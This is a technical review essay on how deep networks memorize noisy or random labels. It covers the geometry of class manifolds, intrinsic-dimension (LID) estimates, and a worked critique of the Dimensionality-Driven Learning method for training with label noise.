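A network trained on fully random labels has no real pattern to learn before it memorizes. In *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, Cory Stephenson, Suchismita Padhy and colleagues studied the mixed case by training VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 with random labels on half of the training images. They used a single low learning rate and no weight decay, and stopped once training accuracy passed 99% or after 1,000 epochs.

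The random label matches the true one by chance for about one image in 100. Stephenson and colleagues allowed this deliberately. If a random label were never the true one, the label "dog" would be weak evidence that the image does not show a dog, and the network could learn from that pattern without memorizing individual images.

The analysis compares four groups of examples. The restored examples are the permuted images, grouped by their true label instead of the label used in training. The table describes each group in the late layers at the epoch with the highest test accuracy and at the end of training.

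| Group | Label in training | Label in analysis | Best epoch | Final epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpermuted | true | true | separable | separable |
| Permuted | random | random | not separable | separable |
| Restored | random | true | separable | less separable than before |
| Test | none | true | separable | similar to restored |

"Separable" here refers to the clouds formed by examples with the same label. To measure capacity, many such clouds are placed in a space of $N$ dimensions and each is assigned at random to one of two sides. The capacity of the representation is the number of clouds per dimension at which a flat boundary can put every cloud on its assigned side for half of the random assignments. For single points, the capacity is 2. Stephenson and colleagues used 50 examples per cloud, so if the examples in a cloud have nothing in common, each counts as a separate point and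 the capacity is 2/50, or 0.04. At the best epoch, the permuted groups were close to this minimum in every layer.

Capacity is higher when the clouds are small and extend in few directions. Class-manifold dimension measures the second property. For each cloud, the position of the boundary depends on one point in particular, the anchor point, and this point changes with the arrangement of the other clouds. Let $\vec{t}$ be a vector of random normal numbers that represents one such arrangement, and $\hat{s}$ the unit vector from the centre of the cloud to its anchor point. The dimension is the average

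$$D = \big\langle (\vec{t}\cdot\hat{s})^2 \big\rangle$$

In a ten-dimensional ball, the anchor point always lies along $\vec{t}$, and the average is 10. If we squeeze the ball into a needle, the anchor point is always near one of the two tips, and the average drops to about 1. The class-manifold radius $R$ is the typical distance from the centre of the cloud to the anchor point, divided by the centre's distance from the origin.

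For clouds with randomly placed centres, these two numbers approximately determine the capacity $\alpha$:

$$\frac{1}{\alpha} = \int_{-\infty}^{R\sqrt{D}} \frac{(R\sqrt{D}-t)^2}{R^2+1}\,\frac{e^{-t^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dt$$

With a radius of 1, lowering the dimension from 20 to 10 raises the capacity from about 0.095 to 0.18. A representation would then need about 550 dimensions instead of 1,050 to hold 100 separable classes. Strong correlations between the centres lower the capacity.

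At the best epoch, class-manifold dimension and radius fell through the deeper layers for the restored examples, just as they did for test images. The network had grouped these images by what they show, despite their incorrect training labels. By the final epoch, the dimension and radius of the permuted groups also fell significantly from the last convolutional layers onward. In the early layers, the geometry hardly changed between the two epochs, and images with random labels remained grouped with others of their true class.

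The late layers achieved this partly by making the true classes less separable, and their capacity for the restored groups fell below its value at the best epoch. A larger radius, a higher dimension or more strongly correlated centres could each cause this fall, but Stephenson and colleagues discuss it only in terms of capacity.

The pattern was similar in two other networks on CIFAR-100. The permuted groups became separable only in the last two layers of ResNet-18 and in the last three of AlexNet, where the effect was smaller. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, ResNet-18 memorized only some of the random labels, and again did so in its last two layers. Memorization started earlier in a fully connected network with five hidden layers trained on artificial data, where the permuted groups became more separable beginning with the second layer. Memorization may therefore be confined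 to the last few layers only in deep convolutional networks.

### Resetting one layer

Measurements at each layer show where memorization appears, but not which layers have to change to remove it. To test this, Stephenson and colleagues took the fully trained VGG-16 and returned one layer's weights to their values at an earlier epoch, leaving all other weights unchanged.

Resetting the last convolutional layer to its weights from earlier in training restored most of the lost accuracy. The network was then more than 90% as accurate on test images as the best early-stopped model, even though the three fully connected layers that follow kept their final weights. The earlier layers must therefore have kept nearly all the information needed to recognize the true classes, and the fully connected layers could still use it. Resetting an early layer didn't restore accuracy, and the network performed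 worse the further back in training the restored weights came from.

In AlexNet, resetting the last layer recovered a significant part of the lost accuracy. In ResNet-18, the last two layers mattered, and resetting the final layer worked best with its weights from epoch 0, before any training.

Resetting a layer gives stronger evidence than a curve of dimension over time because it intervenes on a specific part of the network. However, it changes everything the layer computes, so it does not show that a lower dimension restored the accuracy. Stephenson and colleagues also found that the weights of the early layers took longer to settle than those of the late layers, even though early representations settle first. Measuring weights can therefore give a different order of events from measuring representations.

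### Why one measure falls while another rises

As the network memorizes, the class-manifold dimension of the permuted groups falls, but the LID score rises in the experiments of Ma and colleagues. The two results are compatible because class-manifold dimension is computed separately for each set of examples with the same label, while the LID score is computed over all points regardless of label.

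On CIFAR-100, the LID score depends mostly on how the classes lie relative to each other, while class-manifold dimension depends mostly on the shape of each class. A batch of 128 images contains on average 1.28 images from each of the 100 classes, so nearly all of an image's 20 nearest neighbours in the batch must come from other classes.

On CIFAR-10, the LID score depends on both how many of an image's neighbours belong to its own group and how close they are. Suppose that 12 of an image's 20 neighbours belong to its group and lie half as far away as the other eight, which are all at the same distance. The LID estimate is 2.4. If the group contracts until those 12 neighbours are only a quarter as far away as the others, the estimate falls to 1.2. If six of the 12 instead leave the group and move out to the distance of the other eight, the estimate rises to 4.8.

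Contraction of the groups that share a training label would thus lower the LID score, so a rise must have another cause. The restored and test groups suggest that images of the same true class move farther apart. Ma and colleagues computed their curves on test images, which have no training labels, so the test groups of Stephenson and colleagues are the closest comparison. On training images, which the D2L scheme uses, both changes occur at once and push the score in opposite directions. The score could rise while images of the same true class spread out, then fall once the network has packed the images tightly by training label. Neither team tested this.

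Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, report another result that seems to have the wrong sign. They measured the region of input space that a network assigns to a class with at least 50% probability. CIFAR-10's input space has 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value in an image. Most points in it look like noise to a person, but the network assigns class probabilities to all of them.

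Fort and colleagues' method relies on how the dimensions of two flat surfaces determine whether they meet. In three dimensions, a line and a plane usually intersect but two lines usually don't, because the dimensions of the two surfaces must add up to at least three. They drew a random flat slice of $d$ dimensions through a training image of another class, then used gradient descent on the image to search the slice for a point that the network assigned to the target class. If the search starts to succeed at $d^*$ dimensions, the region of such points has an effective dimension of about $3{,}072 - d^*$. Li and colleagues had earlier used random slices in a similar way, but through the space of weights.

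For a 20-layer residual network trained on the true labels, every class region had more than 3,000 dimensions. After training on randomly reshuffled labels, the search needed significantly larger slices, so the regions had a lower dimension. Memorization goes with a lower dimension here, the reverse of what Ansuini and colleagues found in the late layers.

A simple linear network shows how both can be true. If it keeps 50 of the 3,072 input directions, its representation has 50 dimensions, and the set of inputs that share any one representation has the other 3,022. The fewer directions the network keeps, the more dimensions that set has. Real networks are not linear, but the cutting-plane result fits Arpit and colleagues' earlier finding that networks trained on noise have class boundaries close to many data points.

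The dimension of the class regions also fell and then rose during ordinary training on the correct labels of CIFAR-10, and the regions were hardest to find at an intermediate stage. Averaging the predictions of several networks improved accuracy but lowered the dimension, so even this measure does not always rise when generalization improves.

### The width of the network

Stephenson and colleagues also varied the width of ResNet-18, meaning the number of units in its layers, and trained it on CIFAR-100 with 10% of the labels permuted. As the width increased, test accuracy at the end of training improved, then got worse, then improved again, a pattern known as double descent. The class-manifold dimension of the test images fell when accuracy improved and rose when it got worse. The radius and the correlation between centres each changed in only one direction.

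This is the clearest evidence in their paper that memorization can raise the dimension of the true classes. The measurements come from test images, as in the 2018 curves, and of the three geometric quantities, only dimension changed direction along with accuracy. But the comparison is between networks of different widths at the end of training, not between epochs. Stephenson and colleagues suggest that a wider layer gives each cloud more directions to extend into, but also more room, which lets the clouds take up fewer directions at the boundary. They leave open why one effect outweighs the other at a given width.

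Very wide networks may change little at the second-to-last layer. In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) compared networks trained on clean labels with networks trained on noisy ones. They used a fully connected network with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST images, and a network with four convolutional layers on all of CIFAR-10.

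Their measure, information imbalance, tests whether close neighbours in one representation are still close in another. For each of $N$ images, one finds its nearest neighbour in representation $A$ and looks up that neighbour's rank by distance in representation $B$, counting from zero. Averaging the ranks gives

$$\Delta(A \to B) = \frac{2}{N}\,\big\langle r^B \mid r^A = 0 \big\rangle$$

With 2,000 images, unrelated representations produce an average rank of 1,000 and an imbalance of 1. An average rank of 20 gives an imbalance of 0.02. The imbalance can differ by direction, and if $A$ predicts the neighbours in $B$ better than $B$ predicts those in $A$, then $A$ is more informative.

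As the networks grew wider, the imbalance between the hidden layers of clean and noisy networks shrank toward zero in both directions, so in very wide networks the second-to-last layer hardly differed between clean and noisy training. Umar and colleagues found the difference in the next step, from that layer to the outputs that the network turns into class probabilities. The hidden layer predicted the neighbours in the output layer well when the labels were clean, especially on MNIST, but less well as the share of noisy labels grew. Networks trained on the same noisy labels from different starting weights also disagreed in their outputs, even when their hidden layers agreed.

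The hidden layer did depend on the noise in smaller networks. In the narrowest ones, training with some label noise gave slightly more informative representations than training with clean labels. In networks with more parameters than training examples, clean labels gave more informative representations, but the difference disappeared at the largest widths.

This suggests that the LID signal at the second-to-last layer could be weak or absent in very wide networks. It isn't proof, because information imbalance uses only the order of the neighbours, while LID uses the ratios of their distances, which can change even if the order stays the same. Umar and colleagues also did not measure dimension or follow the representations over training. One could instead measure LID on the outputs, where the noise has a clear effect, but the number of classes limits the dimension there, and in the random-label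 network of Ansuini and colleagues the estimate was already close to that limit.

The hidden layer's robustness also has a limit. When Umar and colleagues replaced every MNIST label with a random one, a classifier trained on the hidden layer to recognize the true digits was less accurate than one trained on a layer with random, untrained weights. So memorization had changed the second-to-last layer itself, as it did the late layers of VGG-16. This gap in accuracy was smaller in wider networks.

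### Reading random labels at every depth

Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for memorization without adding wrong labels to the main task. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer on ImageNet's normal labels and gave each image a second label chosen at random from 100,000. After each layer they attached a small linear classifier, or head, to predict the random label from that layer's representation. Only the heads learned from the random labels, so training did not push the rest of the network to encode them.

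After the first layer, the head predicted almost none of the random labels correctly. Accuracy rose with depth and reached about 70% at the end of the network. In a control experiment, a head trained on a network with random weights could not fit the labels, which showed that the heads were not memorizing them on their own. On a version of ImageNet with 10% label noise, penalizing the head's accuracy also reduced the number of wrong class labels the network fitted, which links this accuracy to the memorization of noisy labels.

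Becker and colleagues therefore locate memorization mainly in the late layers, as Stephenson and colleagues do, but with a different kind of network and a much larger dataset. They didn't measure dimension, though, and their result doesn't imply that intrinsic dimension is high in those layers. Low intrinsic dimension doesn't rule out memorization, because a linear head can fit arbitrary labels if the points spread over enough linear directions, and even points on a one-dimensional curve can do that. For example, a curve can twist through 100 dimensions so that a flat boundary can divide any 100 of its points into any two sets.

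The location also depends on the network and how it is trained. Becker and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a 12-layer language model, to classify questions and answers by topic, and random-label accuracy peaked at layer 7 and then declined. When they penalized the last layer of the vision transformer for carrying information about the random labels, random-label accuracy dropped sharply at layer 12 and also fell at layers 10 and 11, but it rose at layers 2 to 6. This penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. Penalizing all 12 layers suppressed the random labels throughout the network but did not improve test accuracy.

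If a training method keeps the dimension of the second-to-last layer low, memorization could move to earlier layers, and a LID score computed only at the second-to-last layer would not detect it.

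## Why fitting a wrong label could raise the estimate

For the LID score to fall and then rise, wrong labels must have little effect early in training and a large effect later. Mathematical analyses explain this order fairly well, but not why fitting a wrong label would change the dimension of a representation. Ma and colleagues proposed that the dimension changes because a mislabelled example becomes an outlier among the images that share its label.

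### Why wrong labels have little effect at first

In *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, Stephenson and colleagues separate the part of the training signal that depends on the labels from the part that does not. A classifier computes a number $N_c(x)$ for each class $c$ and converts these numbers into probabilities. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the training label $y$. Its average over the training set is

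$$\mathcal{L} = -\big\langle N_y(x) \big\rangle + \Big\langle \ln \sum_c e^{N_c(x)} \Big\rangle$$

Only the first term contains the labels, so the gradient also has a label-dependent part and a label-independent part. Take the weight that connects unit $\beta$ of the second-to-last layer to class $\alpha$. Let $\phi_\beta(x)$ be the unit's activation for image $x$ and $\bar\phi_\beta$ its average over all images. The two parts are

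$$-\big\langle \mathbf{1}[y=\alpha]\,(\phi_\beta(x)-\bar\phi_\beta)\big\rangle \quad\text{and}\quad \big\langle P(\alpha\mid x)\,(\phi_\beta(x)-\bar\phi_\beta)\big\rangle$$

where $\mathbf{1}[y=\alpha]$ is 1 for images with label $\alpha$ and 0 for the rest, and $P(\alpha\mid x)$ is the probability that the network gives to class $\alpha$.

At the start of training, the network gives every class about the same probability. The label-independent part is then a constant times the average deviation from the mean, which is zero. The label-dependent part is large only if images with the same label activate the unit similarly. Correctly labelled images often do, but random labels have no relation to the activations, so their deviations average to about zero.

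For example, CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class. If half of the labels are random, about 250 images get any given label at random, and their average deviation is typically about $1/\sqrt{250}$, or 6%, of a single image's. If the true class shifts the unit's activation by half a standard deviation, the average deviation of the 250 correctly labelled images is 50% of a single image's, about eight times as large.

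The gradients that Stephenson and colleagues measured in VGG-16 agreed with this. At first, the correctly labelled images contributed far more to the label-dependent part of the gradient than the randomly labelled ones, but by the last phase of training both groups contributed similarly to the total gradient. Stephenson and colleagues also ruled out vanishing gradients as the reason early layers memorize so little, because the gradients in those layers did not become small until well after memorization.

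This argument assumes that each step uses the whole training set, whereas real training uses small batches, and it holds only while the network is close to its starting weights. A network can also learn something useful from random labels. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, trained VGG-16 on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with entirely random labels and then on 25,000 other images. In one setup, the pretrained network learned the second set faster than a network that started from scratch, even when they first scaled the pretrained weights back to their original size.

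Maennel and colleagues trace part of this benefit to the first layer. They proved that training on random labels aligns the main directions of the first-layer weights with the main directions in which the data vary, provided the inputs come from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero and the starting weights favour no direction. They saw approximately the same alignment with real images. In another setup, with a different scale of starting weights and a different number of random classes, the later layers had specialized so much that the network learned the second set more slowly. Even when all the labels are random, the early layers still pick up the structure of the images, which fits the finding that the geometry of these layers hardly changes while the late layers memorize.

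### Why the network fits them later

Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, proved that both stages occur even in a linear classifier. Their data form two Gaussian clusters centred on $+\mathbf{v}$ and $-\mathbf{v}$. Each label has probability $\Delta$ of being replaced by a coin flip, so a share $\Delta/2$ of the labels is wrong. The proof applies to very large datasets in which the variation along each coordinate is small and the number of dimensions is between $1-\Delta/2$ and 1 times the number of examples.

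Early in training, gradient descent moves the classifier toward the correct boundary. Its accuracy on the mislabelled examples, judged by their true labels, rises from about 50% to more than 99.99%, but it eventually fits every wrong label.

An example's influence on the gradient is proportional to the error on its training label. Suppose that 20% of the labels are wrong and the classifier gives every example's true class the same probability $p$. A correctly labelled example then pulls the classifier toward the correct boundary with strength $1-p$, and a mislabelled one pulls it away with strength $p$. Averaged over all examples, these pulls are 0.4 and 0.1 at $p = 0.5$, so the correct labels dominate. At $p = 0.8$ both are 0.16, so they cancel along the line between the clusters, and the remaining corrections depend on how individual examples differ from their cluster. With enough dimensions,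 the classifier can use these differences to fit every wrong label.

With 20% wrong labels, the number of dimensions must be at least 0.8 times the number of examples. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, that would be 40,000 input dimensions, but the images have only 3,072. Liu and colleagues still saw the same order in a 34-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped. The network first predicted the true class of many mislabelled images and later their wrong labels.

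Han, Huang and colleagues extended the theory to a network with a hidden layer in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025). Each artificial input has two patches. One contains a fixed signal whose sign gives the true class, and the other contains random noise unique to that input. The researchers track how strongly the weights respond to the signal and to each training example's noise patch.

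At the end of the first stage, the network responds more strongly to the signal than to the noise patch, and it assigns every training example to its true class, including the mislabelled ones. Later, for a fixed share of the examples, all of them mislabelled, the response to the noise patch becomes stronger and the network predicts the wrong label. The proof requires a two-layer convolutional network with a fixed second layer, label-flip rates below one half, and a patch dimension at least on the order of the square of the number of examples. For 1,000 examples, that is about a million dimensions.

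Neither theory gives the dimension of a representation, and the linear classifier has no hidden layer to measure. But a rough count suggests why memorization should change the representation in networks of ordinary width. At a capacity of two points per dimension, a last layer with 512 inputs could fit arbitrary two-class labels for only about 1,000 points, while CIFAR-10 with 40% noise has 20,000 wrong labels. The last layer cannot fit that many from the early representation, so the layers before it have to move the mislabelled images. They would not have to if the second-to-last layer were wide enough, which may partly explain why Umar and colleagues found hidden layers almost unaffected by moderate label noise in very wide networks.

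### The mislabelled example as an outlier

Ma and colleagues offer one possible explanation. Suppose a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog". Early in training, its representation lies among those of other cats. As the network fits the label, the representation moves toward those of dogs, and more of its nearest neighbours are dogs. But the photograph still shows a cat, so its representation is an outlier among them. In Ma and colleagues' account, the space around the outlier has to become higher-dimensional to accommodate it, which raises the LID estimate there.

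The estimate rises at an outlier because the outlier's neighbours are all at nearly the same distance from it. Suppose its four nearest neighbours are at distances 0.85, 0.9, 0.95 and 1. The logarithms of these distances are −0.163, −0.105, −0.051 and 0, with a mean of −0.080, so the estimated dimension is 1/0.080, or about 12.5. Four evenly spaced neighbours, at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, give an estimate of 1.7.

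All five points can lie on a line, with the outlier at 0 and the others between 0.85 and 1, so that the true dimension is 1. The estimate is still high because all four neighbours lie within the last 15% of the radius. Most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball also lies close to its boundary, and the formula gives a high estimate in both cases. The LID score can therefore rise because some points sit apart from their neighbours, even if the surface on which the representations lie gains no dimensions. Ma and colleagues describe the change as an expansion of the local subspace, but their explanation does not require the subspace to expand.

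The estimate at an outlier depends on how large the gap is relative to the width of the group. If the group shrinks to half its width, so that the neighbours are at 0.925, 0.95, 0.975 and 1, the estimate doubles to about 26. Tighter classes therefore raise the estimate at the remaining outliers.

The LID score is a plain average, so a few outliers can also have a large effect on it. If 95% of the points have an estimate of 8 and 5% have an estimate of 40, the score is 9.6, or 20% above 8. Averaging the inverses and inverting the result gives 8.3, only 4% above 8. Comparing the two averages during training would help show whether a rise comes from a minority of isolated points or from most of the points. Ma and colleagues report only the plain average.

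They support their account with an analogy to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that such alterations tend to raise the LID around an input. The attacker moves the input toward another class, as training does with a mislabelled example. The analogy makes the account plausible, but it doesn't test what happens when a network fits wrong labels.

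At high noise rates, a mislabelled image is also one of many in its labelled class rather than a lone outlier. With 40% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, about 3,000 of the 5,000 images labelled "dog" show dogs, and the other 2,000 come from the nine other classes, about 222 from each. A random batch of 128 images therefore contains about eight correctly labelled dogs and five other images mislabelled "dog". Whether a cat among those five is an outlier depends on how far the network has moved each of the mislabelled images.

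### From training examples to test images

The outlier explanation concerns mislabelled training examples, but the 2018 curves show the LID score of test images, which have no wrong labels to fit. The explanation needs a further step to connect the two.

One possibility is that when the network moves a particular photograph of a cat toward the dogs, similar test images move with it and become outliers too. Han and colleagues assume such a resemblance between training and test inputs in their theory and don't explain how it arises. Each of their test inputs contains the noise patch of a randomly chosen training example, with some fresh noise added. Under this assumption, they prove that memorization leaves a test error of at least half the smaller of the two label-flip rates. If every test input had entirely new noise, the high dimension of the space would make its noise patch almost perpendicular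 to all the memorized ones, and memorization would hardly affect it.

Memorization may also spread out the whole class. Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization-Dilation*, reason that a network tends to give similar inputs similar representations. To fit random wrong labels, it has to separate images that have no systematic difference, which they argue makes it less consistent on new images. They measured memorization by summing the distance from each relabelled training image to the average test image of its true class. They measured dilation by how widely the test images of a class scatter relative to the distances between classes.

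Their networks had nine hidden layers of 2,048 units each and learned to distinguish two classes from MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 or SVHN, with label noise rates from 2.5% to 40%. Under cross-entropy, the square root of dilation grew approximately in proportion to memorization when memorization was not too large. The slope of this relation was the same under label smoothing, which replaces each hard label with a slightly less certain one. Label smoothing reduced memorization, and dilation was correspondingly lower. Training with squared error gave a different relation.

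Nguyen and colleagues then built a mathematical model of this relation. Suppose that a share $\eta$ of the examples have wrong labels and the class centres are a distance $d$ apart. To move the mislabelled examples all the way to their assigned class, the network has to accept a spread of at least

$$r = \frac{\eta\, d^2}{C}$$

in each class, where $C$ is a constant. Twice as many wrong labels require twice the spread. The network balances the benefit of fitting the wrong labels against the cost of this spread, and for low noise they proved that the best compromise has less relative spread with label smoothing than with cross-entropy.

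The model covers two classes with fixed centres and leaves out memorization of correctly labelled examples. It also assumes a linear link between memorization and dilation because the experiments suggested one. The evidence that memorizing training images scatters test images therefore comes from the experiments, and the model only shows what follows from it.

Dilation can occur without a rise in dimension. In the main experiments, the measured layer had only two units, so its representations could have at most two dimensions, yet the classes still spread out. Spreading a whole cloud of points out evenly also leaves the LID estimate unchanged.

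Dilation can still raise the LID score when an image's neighbours come from several classes, as they do in small batches. When 12 of a CIFAR-10 image's 20 neighbours were in its own class and half as far away as the other eight, the estimate was 2.4. If the class spreads out until those 12 are 0.8 times as far away as the others, the estimate rises to 7.5. This would raise the score on test images without new directions of variation or distinct outliers. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure LID, so this link remains untested.

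Results from Umar and colleagues suggest that the effect on test images depends on network width. When networks with different starting weights learned the same noisy labels, the close neighbours of a test image in the hidden layers differed most between networks around the widths where test error peaked. One would expect this if memorization scatters test images differently in each network. In very wide networks, a test image had almost the same close neighbours in every network, so dilation there may be as weak as the LID signal.

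### What happens when memorization is complete

A mislabelled example is an outlier only while its representation lies apart from those of other examples with the same label. Late in training, networks often show neural collapse, which Vardan Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. The representations of training images with the same label move toward a single point, and the points for different labels end up equally far apart. Nguyen and colleagues note that earlier work found neural collapse even when every label was random. A cat image labelled "dog" would then lie among the dog images and no longer be an outlier.

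*Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) gives conditions for the first part of the collapse. If the training loss is small and the weights have nearly stopped changing, the variation within each class must be close to zero. Small loss means that the network fits the labels it was given. If the theorem's other assumptions also hold under label noise, nearly complete memorization would therefore bring all examples with the same assigned label close together, including the mislabeled ones.

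If complete memorization collapsed training images into tight groups by label, it could lower their LID score on CIFAR-10 and raise it on CIFAR-100, which has more classes. On CIFAR-10, about 12 of an image's 20 nearest neighbours in a batch could share its label. If those 12 were only 1% as far away as the rest, the estimate would fall to about 0.4. On CIFAR-100, 28% of images would have no other image with the same label in their batch. Their neighbours would all belong to other groups, and if the distances to them differed by at most 1%, the estimate for these images would be around 200. Collapse with correct labels would have the same effect, so the change in score would not be specific to wrong labels.

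Nguyen and colleagues point out that a network can also memorize correctly labelled training images, which pulls the training groups together again but leaves the test images spread out. On CIFAR-10, the LID score of the training images could then fall late in training while that of the test images stayed high. To test this, one could compute both scores in the same run and keep training well past the point where the network has fitted every label.

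Bathula and Joshi observed that the effective rank of the last-layer gradients falls after memorization, and they proved why wrong labels can raise it. The effective rank increases when a direction gains variance, as long as that direction's share of the total variance is below one divided by the effective rank. If three directions have shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, for example, the effective rank is 2.2 and the threshold is 45%. Adding variance to either of the two smaller directions therefore raises the rank, while adding it to the largest lowers it. Wrong labels can raise the rank by adding variance to weak directions or creating new ones.

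Bathula and Joshi's theorem applies to a single moment in training and covers only cases where the mislabelled examples add a sufficiently small amount of variance. For random wrong labels, they also show when new directions should appear, in an analysis that keeps the network's predictions and representations fixed. The later fall is an observation that does not follow from the theorem, and it is not evidence that the dimension of the representation falls again.

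## Dimensionality-Driven Learning: changing the loss at the turning point

If memorization raises the LID score, a rise is a reason to trust the training labels less from that epoch on. Ma and colleagues based a training scheme on this idea, Dimensionality-Driven Learning (D2L). The network trains on the given labels until its LID score starts to rise. After that, the training target for each image is a mixture of the given label and the network's prediction. D2L doesn't need a set of clean labels or an estimate of the noise rate.

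The mixed target comes from *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping* (2014), by Scott Reed and colleagues. A partly trained network often assigns a mislabelled image to its true class, so the network's prediction can offset some of the error in the label. Reed and colleagues kept the mixing proportions fixed throughout training. According to *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction* (2019), the prediction had a weight of 0.2 in the "hard" version, which uses only the most probable class, and 0.05 in the "soft" version, which uses all the class probabilities. D2L adds a rule for when to start mixing and how much weight to give the prediction.

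*Learning with Noisy Ground Truth* (2024) accordingly lists D2L as an improved form of bootstrapping. It describes the improvement as reweighting samples, which is slightly misleading because D2L gives every image's label the same weight within an epoch.

### The steps of the algorithm

In each epoch, D2L goes through these steps:

1. Train the network for one epoch on the current targets. At the start of training these are the given labels.
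2. Compute the LID score from ten random batches of 128 training images.
3. Once $w$ epochs have passed, compare the new score with those of the $w$ preceding epochs. If it is more than two standard deviations above their mean, treat this as the turning point.
4. When this happens for the first time, restore the network's weights from the end of the previous epoch.
5. From then on, recalculate the mixture of label and prediction after every epoch.

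Step 2 adds only 1 to 2% to the training time. The ten batches contain 81,280 pairs of images, compared with about 1.25 billion in the whole CIFAR-10 training set.

The algorithm uses the LID score to decide when to change the targets and as one of the numbers that set the mixture. Ma and colleagues compare D2L to simulated annealing, an optimization method that makes large random moves at first and smaller ones as a "temperature" falls, and they describe D2L as a search for the best trade-off between dimension and prediction performance. The comparison is loose, because the loss contains no term for dimension and so training never minimizes the score directly.

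### When the test detects a rise

Ma and colleagues use a window of $w$ epochs to give the network time to settle and to reduce the effect of random variation between epochs. They do not state the value of $w$ in the paper, although it strongly affects what the test can detect.

Suppose that the score has been rising by the same amount $s$ in every epoch, without any random variation, for long enough to fill the window. The $w$ preceding scores are then $s, 2s, \dots, ws$ below the current one. Their mean is $s(w+1)/2$ below it, and their standard deviation is $s\sqrt{(w^2-1)/12}$. The test detects the rise if

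$$\frac{w+1}{2} > 2\sqrt{\frac{w^2-1}{12}}$$

Squaring both sides and dividing by $w+1$ gives $3(w+1) > 4(w-1)$, or $w < 7$. The rate $s$ cancels out, so a steep rise is no easier to detect than a gentle one. With a window of 5, the current score is $3s$ above the mean and the threshold is $2.83s$, so the test detects the rise. With a window of 10, the score is $5.5s$ above the mean but the threshold is $5.74s$, so it doesn't. (This uses the population standard deviation, which divides by $w$. With the sample version, which divides by $w-1$, the test works only for a window of 2.)

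A longer window can still detect the beginning of a rise while it includes some of the earlier low scores. If the score falls steadily and then rises at the same rate, a window of 5 detects the change three epochs after the minimum, and a window of 10 detects it six epochs after. D2L then goes back only one epoch, so with the window of 10, the restored network has already trained for five epochs past the minimum. Any wrong labels it fitted in that time would still affect its weights.

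Shorter windows give more false alarms. If the score has no trend and its deviations are independent across epochs and normally distributed, a window of 5 gives a false alarm in about 9% of epochs and a window of 20 in about 4%. Over a few dozen such epochs, either window is likely to give at least one false alarm.

Training with correct labels creates this situation, since the score then levels off at its lowest value. A false alarm should do little harm there, because the network's predictions match most of the labels, and mixing a label with an identical prediction leaves the label unchanged. The results are consistent with this, as D2L was between 0.04 and 0.4 percentage points more accurate than ordinary training on all four datasets when the labels were correct.

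### How much weight the given label keeps

Let $y$ be the given label and $\hat y$ the network's predicted class, each written as a vector with a 1 for that class and a 0 for every other. After the turning point, the target at epoch $i$ is

$$y^* = \alpha_i\, y + (1-\alpha_i)\,\hat y, \qquad \alpha_i = \exp\left(-\frac{i}{T}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{LID}_i}{\min_{j<i}\mathrm{LID}_j}\right)$$

Here $\mathrm{LID}_i$ is the LID score at epoch $i$ and $T$ is the planned number of epochs. The exponent is the fraction of training completed, multiplied by the ratio of the current score to the lowest earlier one. Before the turning point, $\alpha$ is 1 and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy.

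The table gives the weight of the given label in a run of 120 epochs, the length that Ma and colleagues used for CIFAR-10.

| Epoch | Score equal to its past minimum | Score 1.5 times the minimum | Score twice the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| 60 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| 90 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 120 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

Much of the correction depends on the epoch number rather than the dimension. At epoch 60, the prediction has a weight of 0.39 if the score is at its minimum. A 50% rise in the score adds only 0.13, the same increase as reaching epoch 90 with no rise. At the last epoch, the prediction has a weight of 0.63 even if the score is still at its minimum.

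Ma and colleagues write that the ratio exceeds 1 as expansion begins, and that the weight then starts to favour the predicted label. But even when the ratio stays at 1, the weight on the given label falls with every epoch. If the exponent used the ratio minus 1, the given label would keep its full weight until the score rose above its minimum, and the correction would depend on expansion as they describe.

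If D2L keeps the LID score near its minimum, the ratio stays close to 1 and the weight stays close to $e^{-i/T}$, which doesn't depend on any measurement of the network. In that case, the LID score mainly determines when the mixing starts.

The weight also depends on how long the experimenter plans to train. If the score has not risen, the given label has a weight of 0.61 at epoch 60 of a 120-epoch run but 0.74 at epoch 60 of a 200-epoch run, even if the two networks have memorized the same number of wrong labels.

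### What the mixed target does to a mislabelled image

Suppose a photograph of a cat is labeled "dog", and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 and "dog" 0.1. Under cross-entropy, the correction to each class's output is proportional to the target minus the probability. If the target is the given label, the corrections are +0.9 for "dog" and −0.8 for "cat". If the label has a weight of 0.61, they shrink to +0.51 and −0.41, and with a weight of 0.37 they are +0.27 and −0.17. Training still moves the network toward the wrong label, but less strongly.

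The corrections reach zero when the probabilities match the target, which is $\alpha$ for "dog" and $1-\alpha$ for "cat". If $\alpha$ is above 0.5, the network's prediction changes to "dog" before that point, and the target then becomes 100% "dog". In this case the mixture slows memorization but does not prevent it. If $\alpha$ is below 0.5, the network can match the target and still classify the image as a cat.

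$\alpha$ falls below 0.5 at epoch 84 of 120 if the LID score does not rise, and at epoch 56 if the score is 1.5 times its minimum. This calculation treats each image separately, but in practice all images share the same weights, and the learning rate also limits how much the network can memorize. In the CIFAR-10 runs, the learning rate had fallen to a hundredth of its initial value after epoch 80. Slowing memorization may therefore be enough if the learning rate drops before the network has fitted most of the wrong labels.

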